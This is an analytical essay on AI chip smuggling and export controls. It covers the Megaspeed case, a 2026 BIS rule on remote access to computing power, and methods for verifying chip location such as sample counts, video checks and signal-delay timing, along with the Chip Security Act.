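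Criminal cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants charged in six investigations in connection with the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Import figures for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imply an average price of about $34,000 per chip, and at that price $2 billion would buy about 59,000 chips. If the allegations are true, smugglers moved at least tens of thousands of chips.

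An estimate of the total must also include undetected shipments, which requires assumptions about how often smugglers are caught. The estimate also depends on how many of the chips bought by suspected but uncharged buyers are counted as diverted. Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 chips by November 2025, so counting all of them instead of none would raise the total by more than twice the minimum from the criminal cases.

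Smuggling estimates also leave out chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. A chip that stays in Malaysia and is used this way has not been smuggled, but it may be just as useful to the Chinese company as a chip in Shanghai. Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling and also did business that made this kind of remote use possible.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed grew out of the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, traces Megaspeed's ownership through company records. The company was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, when its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who ran Megaspeed, is also named Huang Le. In November 2023 a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner. Both companies list Tan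 Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as their only director.

By 2024, Alice Huang had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited in a news story on MEXC. More than half of this was from the Blackwell line, Nvidia's newest at the time.

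In December 2026, Reuters reported on 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists the largest of them. The total overstates the size of Megaspeed's business, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, and Reuters could not establish which transactions were completed.

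| Other party | What the entry covers | Recorded amount |
|---|---|---|
| Apex, a customer owned by Alibaba | deposit for 615 computing systems | $2.12 billion |
| Apex | deposit for 440 Blackwell systems | $1.52 billion |
| Apex | 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity | $1.1 billion |
| Apex | 2,248 computing modules | $445 million |
| Aivres, a supplier in California | 249 GB300 modules | $804 million |
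| Aivres | 2,362 servers with H100 chips | $578 million |
| Aivres | 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million |
| YTL DC South, a Malaysian landlord | 96 megawatts of data center space for seven years | $897 million |

Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which trains its own AI models. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023.

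The entries suggest that Megaspeed bought hardware for particular Apex contracts. Apex's $445 million agreement covers 2,248 modules, the number of H200 servers that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered from Aivres. Apex's two large deposits each come to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's GB300 modules cost about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the extra components it ordered for them. Apex therefore seems to have advanced roughly the full price of the machines it was going to rent.

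### What the visits and inquiries found

Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centers saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to inventory details shared with American officials and reported in a story that Crypto News Navigator reposted. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centers.

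Nvidia's public statements were much more confident. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be", and Thairath Online quotes it as saying it had accounted for all of them. Nvidia may have had a full count and chosen not to release it, but without that count outsiders could not compare its total with the customs figures, which imply that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands of Blackwells.

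Chips in a warehouse aren't proof of smuggling, because Megaspeed was still adding data center space and chips can arrive before the building is ready. At the ratio of chips to power planned for G42's licensed chips, the 96 megawatts from YTL would support about 34,000 GB300s. But stored chips are also the easiest to move after an inspector leaves. Tom's Hardware describes cases where companies allegedly removed chips from servers after an inspection. It also describes an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits before sending the chips on.

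American officials had been suspicious of the gap between Megaspeed's imports and its declared data center capacity. Comparing the two is a useful check because it needs no access to the operator's computers. An investigator can compare customs records with leases and electricity connections, which are hard to hide at this scale, and then visit only the companies whose figures don't match.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement visited Megaspeed together and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. In their statement, the two departments did not say what the visitors counted or which records they saw.

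Nvidia's "no sell" decision may not have stopped the supply. Speedmatrix's records include the $804 million order for GB300 modules from Aivres in July 2025, a month after the decision, and the customs data showed another batch of Blackwells arriving that November. Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered the order, and the November batch may have come from an earlier order. Still, a chipmaker that sells through other companies can enforce a no-sell list only if those companies check it too. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2026 that it was completing its review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

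Nvidia also had a commercial reason to trust its largest customer in the region. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of close ties to Alice Huang, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. Reuters could not verify the reports. Even without those reports, a seller that inspects a multibillion-dollar customer should expect outsiders to want the figures.

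Singapore's police investigated possible offenses under Singaporean law and found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

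On November 23, 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Alibaba disputed Apex's listing and said the company had never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. A listing based on risk needs less evidence than a prosecution, so BIS could have acted earlier. It acted 17 months after the joint visit, when Megaspeed may already have had the chips it wanted.

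Megaspeed announced on November 12 that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and verify its compliance with export rules. A published inventory with serial numbers would help establish where the chips are if someone compared it with the sellers' records. But as the client, Megaspeed can presumably decide what to publish.

### What a visit could not show

Even if the June 2025 visitors had found every chip in its rack in Malaysia, they would not have known whether Alibaba was using the chips. A remote customer has no equipment in the building, and the operator's staff may be the only people on site.

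The visitors would have learned more from the contracts, which name Apex as a customer and give the amount of computing power, the delivery date and the price. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters found no disclosure in the contracts of who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies connected remotely. The records Reuters saw also do not show hardware reaching China. To identify the users, an investigator would have needed login records from Megaspeed and probably from Apex, which could have passed the capacity on to other parts of Alibaba.

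Those records would have exposed commercial secrets. Anyone who read the Apex contracts could have worked out how much computing power Alibaba expected to have outside China and when. Alibaba would have had good reason to object to a visit by an Nvidia employee who could see the records, since Nvidia sells to Alibaba's rivals.

If Alibaba did use the chips remotely, it might not have broken American law. BIS still treated rented computing power as outside the EAR, a position it had reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting was therefore usually safer for a Chinese company than buying. The case is harder when an intermediary buys chips for a Chinese company, because the 2023 rules restricted such purchases. If Apex paid for the machines in advance, BIS could argue that Megaspeed bought them for Alibaba. Megaspeed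 could answer that it owned them, kept them in Malaysia and sold only a service.

In the November rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier deals like this one. Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims "contestable", and the courts may have to decide them.

The ownership test would also have given different results for the two companies. Apex is owned by Alibaba, whose headquarters are in China, so a records check would identify it quickly. Megaspeed's ownership was harder to judge. Its parent was a Singapore company with a Singaporean director, and Nvidia said it had no Chinese shareholders. If that was true and its management was in Singapore, it could buy chips without a license, despite its origins in a Chinese company and its dependence on Chinese money. The public register would not have shown whether someone in China secretly controlled it.

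### Which sales need a license now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rule on November 16, 2026, a week before it announced the Megaspeed listing. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, but BIS still has to enforce it. The rule took effect without prior public comment, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could change the rule afterwards.

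The rule removes the unenforced worldwide license requirement. Whether a sale of advanced computing items needs a license now depends on the destination, the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and the use of the data center.

BIS restored the earlier requirements for several groups of restricted countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This matters because smugglers who can no longer buy easily in Malaysia will look for another country.

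A company like Megaspeed would now need a license for each new shipment to Malaysia, and BIS could again require it to name its customers or admit inspectors. The change adds no conditions on chips already there.

BIS exempted buyers in the five countries if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States, as long as certain reports are filed. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, or whoever else ships or transfers the chips, must file them, so an American buyer does not have to report just because it bought the chips. The supplier knows what it delivered and to whom, but usually not who rents the chips a year later. The buyer is a better source on remote customers, and BIS should have required it to report them.

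The exemption covers only the new requirement for the five countries. An American cloud provider in Malaysia still needs a license to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

### When rented computing power counts as "significant"

The new control on remote access applies worldwide, including to the UAE's approved entities. It covers data centers that supply a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is one of those countries, and the rule treats Hong Kong as part of it.

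"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the same measure BIS used for the national caps in the AI Diffusion Rule. TPP multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 rates about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is about 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. With newer, faster chips, an operator would reach the threshold with fewer of them.

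Apex's contracts would have supplied nearly 24 times the threshold if the 2,248 H200 servers had eight chips each. They would then have held about 18,000 chips, each with the same TPP as an H100.

The threshold still allows serious AI work. If each chip ran as fast as those in DeepSeek's V3 training run, 760 chips could train a similar model in about five months. BIS could lower the threshold, but then it would have to review many more ordinary customers, such as a Chinese manufacturer that runs design software on a few hundred chips.

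An operator must add up the computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing one customer's chips between two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, and no operator would pass the threshold or see all the rentals. Training one large model across the five operators' data centers would be slow and awkward, but answering users' queries from them would be easy.

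It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers in the same data center. BIS refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". An operator with three unrelated Chinese customers, each using 300 H100s, would be below the threshold if it counted each customer separately but above it if it combined their chips. Until BIS clarifies this, combining them is the safer choice.

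### How a duty can begin after delivery

Under the new control, a company needs a license to export a chip if it has "knowledge" that the data center will supply significant computing power to a restricted customer. Knowledge under the EAR includes reason to know, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by refusing to ask about the data center's customers.

A data center may have no Chinese-owned customers at the time of export. BIS covers later customers through an existing category, the "in-country transfer", which includes a change in an item's end use even if the item stays in the same rack. If the data center later begins supplying significant computing power to a Chinese-owned company, the data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license, even if that party had no part in the original sale.

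BIS has regulated the use of the hardware instead of declaring every rental an export. This avoids part of the long dispute about whether the EAR cover services. It also means that a chip that needed no license when it was exported can require one later. That was not true of supercomputers in the 1990s once they had reached a lawful civilian buyer, as long as their use stayed the same.

Operators that were already supplying restricted customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. If BIS takes its 2025 average of 62 days, an operator would have to apply by about December 17. BIS will review applications case by case and warns of "future export restrictions" for operators that miss the deadline. Apex's main agreement with Megaspeed runs until March 2028, so the agreement would probably have needed such a license if Megaspeed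 was still supplying Apex. The Entity List additions have since made new American hardware and spare parts much harder for both companies to get.

BIS also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This requirement is broader than the license test. A Singapore company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder might not have a Chinese ultimate parent, so it might not need a license. A data center operator would still have to look into the shareholder, because a minority stake can come with the power to appoint management.

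BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. These threats give governments a reason to help with investigations that their own law does not require. BIS may hesitate to use them against an ally over one data center.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement for remote access does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". Online retailers and social media companies use them to choose which products, posts or videos to show each person. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

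This distinction between uses is reasonable but difficult to check. The rest of the control depends mainly on who the customer is and how many chips it rents, which an operator can establish from contracts and company records. To rely on this exemption, the operator must also know what the chips are computing.

An operator can't determine how rented chips are used just by knowing the customer's business. Alibaba needs computing power for product recommendations, and it also trains large AI models. It could truthfully describe 5,000 rented chips as supporting its online shops in January and use some of them to train a language model in February. The operator would see the same customer, the same bills and perhaps the same pattern of logins.

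An operator could require the customer to run recommendations on separate servers and to promise in the contract not to use those servers for anything else. It could also ask for a description of the software and reserve the right to audit it. A retailer would probably resist the audit, because its recommendation software and sales data are among its most valuable secrets. Operators will probably rely on written promises unless they find a way to tell recommendation jobs from other jobs without reading the customer's data.

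### A Chinese-owned customer arrives a year later

Suppose an operator in Japan receives 4,000 H100s in January 2027. Japan is not among the countries for which exporters need a license, and the operator is locally owned and has only Japanese customers. The American exporter checks this and ships the chips without a license.

In January 2028, a robotics company registered in Singapore rents 600 of the operator's H100s. Its owner is a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a manufacturer headquartered in Shenzhen. The robotics company is a restricted customer because its ultimate parent is in China. But the 600 chips total only about 9.5 million TPP, so the operator doesn't need a license.

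In April the customer asks for 300 more. The new total of 900 chips would have a TPP of about 14.2 million, which is above the threshold. The operator must either obtain a license before it supplies the extra chips or limit the customer to about 760 chips.

The operator has the best chance of noticing. Its allocation and billing records show when the customer passes 760 chips. To check ownership, it can start with Singapore's company register, which lists directors and shareholders. That would lead to the Cayman company, whose owners may not be on a public register. The operator would then have to ask the customer for a signed ownership chart and compare it with the Shenzhen manufacturer's annual report, which may list its subsidiaries. It should also check who pays the bills, because payments from a Shenzhen bank account for a supposedly independent Singapore company would be a reason to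 ask more questions.

The operator needs to repeat the ownership check when a customer expands or changes hands, and its contract should require the customer to report a change of owner. With only the January check, the operator could have recorded the customer as "Chinese-owned, below the threshold" and then let its sales software approve the extra chips automatically. Or the customer could have been Singaporean in January and sold itself to the Shenzhen manufacturer in March.

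The customer might also resell the capacity. If a Japanese software company rents 1,000 chips and resells access to all of them to a Chinese AI developer, the developer has indirect access and the control still applies. The operator's contract and bills would show only the Japanese company. Network traffic or technical support requests might contain clues, but a careful reseller could hide them.

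The American exporter probably did nothing wrong in 2027, because it had no reason to expect this customer. When the operator orders more chips in 2028, the exporter can ask for an updated list of large customers before shipping, and the operator must then disclose the robotics company or lie. An operator that doesn't need more chips won't have to answer that question unless the first sales contract gave the exporter a right to ask.

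BIS could check too, but it would first need a reason to look. It would have the 2027 export filing, which gives the operator's name and the shipment's value, but no 2028 license application if the operator had missed or ignored the change. BIS might learn of the customer from intelligence, a competitor or a former employee, and then ask to visit. At the data center, an officer should ask for the allocation records, customer contracts and ownership checks, because counting the chips would only show that all 4,000 were in place.

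The officer would need cooperation in Japan, where the authorities might have no case of their own because an operator might break the American rule without breaking Japanese law. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, drew this distinction for Megaspeed in November 2026, when he said that American investigations were continuing but Singapore was focusing on whether the company had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

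The operator could limit what it revealed by giving the officer a list of customers above a certain size, with each one's headquarters, ultimate parent and number of chips. The officer could check the threshold without seeing prices or the customers' data. But to catch resellers or customers split across several accounts, the officer would have to see the underlying records, including those of Japanese customers with no ties to China.

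## Checking where exported chips are: counts, video and signal delay

An officer at a data center with 4,000 chips can often learn whether the operator has sold some of them by checking about 150, provided the officer picks which ones. Avellar, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three ways to check where chips are that could start within about a year: inspecting the site, directing an employee there over video, and timing how quickly a chip replies to a signal. BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could run any of these checks.

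If no license condition requires such a check, the sales contract, the terms of the buyer's approval or a new law would have to require it. Congress was close to passing such a law in early December 2026.

### Counting a random sample

The inspector starts with the seller's list of delivered serial numbers, draws some at random and asks to see those chips. If a share f of the listed chips is missing, each draw has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is there. The chance that k draws all land on such chips is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

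1 − (1 − f)^k

If 2 percent of the chips are missing, 150 random draws have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one missing chip. The chance is slightly higher if the inspector never draws the same number twice.

| Share missing | Missing chips in a cluster of 8,000 | Draws for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 800 | 29 |
| 5 percent | 400 | 59 |
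| 2 percent | 160 | 149 |
| 1 percent | 80 | 299 |
| 0.5 percent | 40 | 598 |

The number of draws needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. Sampling therefore takes little work even at very large sites, but a small missing share there can be a lot of chips. At Stargate UAE, where 350,000 chips are planned, 2 percent would be 7,000. Even if those were only as fast as the older chips DeepSeek used to train V3, they could repeat that training run in about 17 days. The inspector should therefore decide first how many missing chips would matter. Detecting the loss of 700 chips from that site with the same 95 percent confidence would take about 1,500 draws.

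The inspector must choose the sample, because an operator would pick chips it still had and the formula would no longer be valid. The inspector should also keep the serial numbers secret until arrival, and should visit all of an operator's buildings on the same day so that the operator cannot move chips between them. Chips in storage should count only if the operator can produce them. This rule would have settled the main question about Megaspeed's inventory.

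A serial number on a label is weak evidence of a chip's identity because anyone can print a label. A cryptographic signature from the chip itself is better evidence, and newer Nvidia chips can produce one.

Avellar considers inspections effective but expensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. That seems right for BIS, given how few officers it has abroad.

### Directing a camera

In a directed video check, a remote auditor tells an employee with a camera which aisle to walk down and which server to pull out. The auditor still draws the serial numbers, so the sampling formula still applies as long as the video is real. Avellar warns that an operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Live instructions make both harder because the operator doesn't know the requests in advance.

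Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are less willing to rely on video. Their September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only physical inspections and timed signals passed. Video failed on security, as did inspections by mail, inventory software and satellite positioning.

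Video is also weak evidence of location, because a server hall in Malaysia looks much like one in Shenzhen. An operator that had moved the whole cluster could still show the auditor every serial number on the list. Video is more useful for small questions at a site whose location is not in doubt, such as why a dozen chips have stopped replying. Avellar suggests timed signals as the routine check, and video or a visit when something looks wrong.

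### Timing a signed reply

Satellite positioning and internet addresses are unreliable ways to locate a chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper, reports that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also may not reach the inside of a data center, and users can disguise an internet address. The paper favors measuring signal delay because no signal can travel faster than light.

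The check works as follows:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the round trip took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

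The random number stops the operator from preparing a signed reply in advance. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and the signal has to go out and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds means the chip is within 150t km of the server. *AI compute governance* gives the speed of light in optical fiber as about 200 km per millisecond, which makes the limit about 100t km for a signal that travels only through fiber. Radio links are faster than fiber, so only the vacuum figure is a hard limit.

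Suppose the landmark server is in Abu Dhabi and someone has moved a chip to Beijing, about 6,000 km away. The fastest possible reply would take:

- 6,000 ÷ 150 = 40 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum
- 6,000 ÷ 100 = 60 milliseconds in a perfectly straight fiber

If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of Abu Dhabi, so it cannot be in China. The nearest Chinese territory is about 2,400 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 16 milliseconds. But the chip could be in Iran, which is under a much stricter American embargo than China. Iran's mainland coast is about 230 km from Abu Dhabi, so ruling out Iran would require a reply within roughly 1.5 milliseconds.

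A slow reply is much harder to interpret than a fast one. A 70-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Beijing or from one in Abu Dhabi on a congested network. The time the chip spends signing its reply also adds to the delay, which makes the chip look farther away. An operator can hide a chip's true location by adding delay, but it cannot make a distant chip look close because it cannot remove the delay caused by distance.

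For this reason, the IAPS paper distinguishes locating a chip anywhere in the world from the easier task of showing that it is not in a forbidden country. It recommends adding the easier check to chips as soon as possible.

### How accurate the timing is

The IAPS paper expects delay-based methods to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service that located internet addresses to within 100 km across a large part of its coverage area, which is worldwide but focused on the United States. The service is also designed to tolerate dishonest participants. It was not locating AI chips, however, and the time a chip takes to sign its response could make the results worse.

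Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration of the method on Nvidia H100s. CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels 32 km through fiber and back in only a third of a millisecond, so small delays in the network equipment matter.

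Location accuracy of 20 miles would be enough to detect that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that an operator in Abu Dhabi had sold its servers to a company across the street. Better coverage by landmark servers helps detect moves across borders, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 of them.

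### How a smuggler could defeat it

The most direct attack is to steal the chip's key. Someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key and copy it to a cheap computer in Abu Dhabi, which would then reply promptly in place of the chip in Beijing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, which are harder for a smuggler to copy. Their method recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

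A smuggler could also make a chip seem closer than it is by connecting it over a faster line than the verifier assumes. Some systems estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the speed of light in fiber because of detours and congestion. The IAPS paper warns that "dark fiber", spare cable that a user can run privately, avoids much of that delay. A verifier that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum is safe from this trick but gets a less precise location.

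The simplest way to avoid the check is to keep the chip offline. A chip in a crate cannot reply, and Avellar notes that the method therefore reveals little about chips in shipping or storage, when smugglers have often taken them. Chips also stop replying when they break or when the operator isolates a secure network from the internet. An inspector could not treat every missing reply as smuggling, but a contract could require the operator to switch on new chips by a deadline and to explain or produce any that later stopped replying.

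Someone must also keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends that a single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) do this, even if a chip changes hands several times. Without this record, correctly locating a chip within 50 km of Kuala Lumpur would be useless, because nobody would know whether it was supposed to be in Dubai.

### What Nvidia's software sends, and to whom

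Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data center chips. The service was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, and the company presented it mainly as a maintenance tool. Reuters reported at the time that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia had demonstrated the location feature only in private and had not formally confirmed it.

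The operator installs a small program on each server. Nvidia explains that the program reads temperature, power, errors and how busy each chip is, and streams the readings to a cloud service Nvidia runs. It cannot change the server's settings. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can download them as reports.

The service also checks, daily or on request, that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The chip produces an attestation, a signed set of measurements of its own state, and another Nvidia service compares these with the expected values. This check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H200 and KAUST's GH200s. The service can therefore collect temperature readings from many of the chips already abroad but cannot verify their identity.

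On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia would also continue its own site visits. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

Nvidia would therefore receive the data first, and BIS would see the data when it audited the operator. The requirement could cover chips that BIS no longer licenses, including those of G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, if Nvidia counts Core42 as a neocloud. G42 has promised location checks without naming a method, and this would provide one. But American cloud companies abroad would be exempt, as would universities and companies that use their own chips.

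The service covered just over 100,000 chips in November, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. It also depends on the operator to install the program on every server. Nvidia could compare the enrolled chips with its sales records, but those records would not always show which customer has a chip. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, as IBM did with its weather computer in China. To avoid that conflict of interest, CSET recommends that an outside body certified by BIS run the landmark servers.

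### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the House version in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that pressure to act had grown a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China.

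The committee's version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The requirement would apply whether or not the sale needed a license, so it would restore some of the monitoring that BIS gave up in the UAE.

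But the bill does not necessarily require timed signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the main options: periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, signals timed by a landmark server, or another mechanism that Commerce approves. Certification would be the weakest evidence of these, since the company would be vouching for itself. CSET favors initially letting companies choose any method that meets CSET's four criteria, then having BIS decide after a trial period whether to mandate one.

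Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. An operator that knew the inspection date could prepare for it, so the formula's result might not hold. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring short notice and having the inspector draw the sample. Rehman also objects that the one-year deadline is longer than the original bill's, although Commerce may act sooner.

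The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. The original 2025 bill seems to have set a lower threshold for reporting, since CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a duty to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. If sellers have to report only confirmed diversions, they can keep embarrassing suspicions about large customers to themselves.

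By July 2026, the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that the chip bill would be in a package of amendments to the Senate version. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill. Bloomberg reported the same day that the House's defense bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defense bill within days (as cited in AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The act was not yet law, and negotiators may have changed the committee's wording.

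### Back doors, cost and customer trust

Nvidia's trade association, SIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. The company has since announced that it will require customers to use a location tool, which makes it hard to argue that the basic check is infeasible.

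Similar checks are already in use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes companies that time signals to show that data stay in a given country. The engineers it quotes say the difficult part is trusting the reply. That fits the weaknesses that Tee and Happel, and also IAPS, identify, and it is a better objection than SIA's.

SIA also argues that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips abroad. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news report, contrasts this with a letter from companies that back the bill. GeoComply, one of the signers, sells location checks, so it also has a financial interest in the bill.

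Foreign customers have reason to worry about back doors, which are built-in ways for an outsider to access or control a device. Opponents have compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government project that would have let officials read encrypted communications. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper Chip used secret algorithms and was designed to expose the content of messages, while a timed signal carries no information about what the chip is computing. It adds that recent chips already contain the signing features the check needs, so the check would not create a new vulnerability.

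For the timed signal alone, that reply is convincing. The exchange with the landmark server shows that a particular chip exists, that it is switched on and roughly where it is. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each chip is. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it sends, but they still have to accept that Nvidia, which may also supply their competitors, holds the readings.

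Customers may also fear that location checks will lead to kill switches. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. But the IAPS paper proposes that regulators could eventually disable or slow down chips whose location they could not verify. That feature would be a kill switch, and a hacker or a hostile administration might use it. Congress could address this fear by forbidding the government to use location checks to disable chips. That would also make foreign governments less tempted to buy from other suppliers.

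Cost estimates differ, partly because they cover different things. The IAPS paper estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. The simulations are strong evidence about which method is cheaper, but weaker evidence about whether either is worth the money, because nobody knows how many smugglers the checks would deter, and Feldgoise considers that number unknowable.

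Supporters can also argue that location checks would help trade. The IAPS paper suggests that reliable checks could reduce the need for license requirements covering whole countries, and a buyer in Malaysia might well prefer a daily signal to a two-month wait for each shipment. Customers already have 100,000 chips on Fleet Intelligence, so some will accept monitoring. But most of them presumably signed up to get a free maintenance tool, and it is unclear how many would have signed up to help BIS.

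### The right place and the wrong user

A customer in Shenzhen can use a chip in Singapore without moving it. The chip will still reply to a landmark server in Singapore within a millisecond or two, because the timing measures the distance to the chip, not to its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection with a similar example, in which a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

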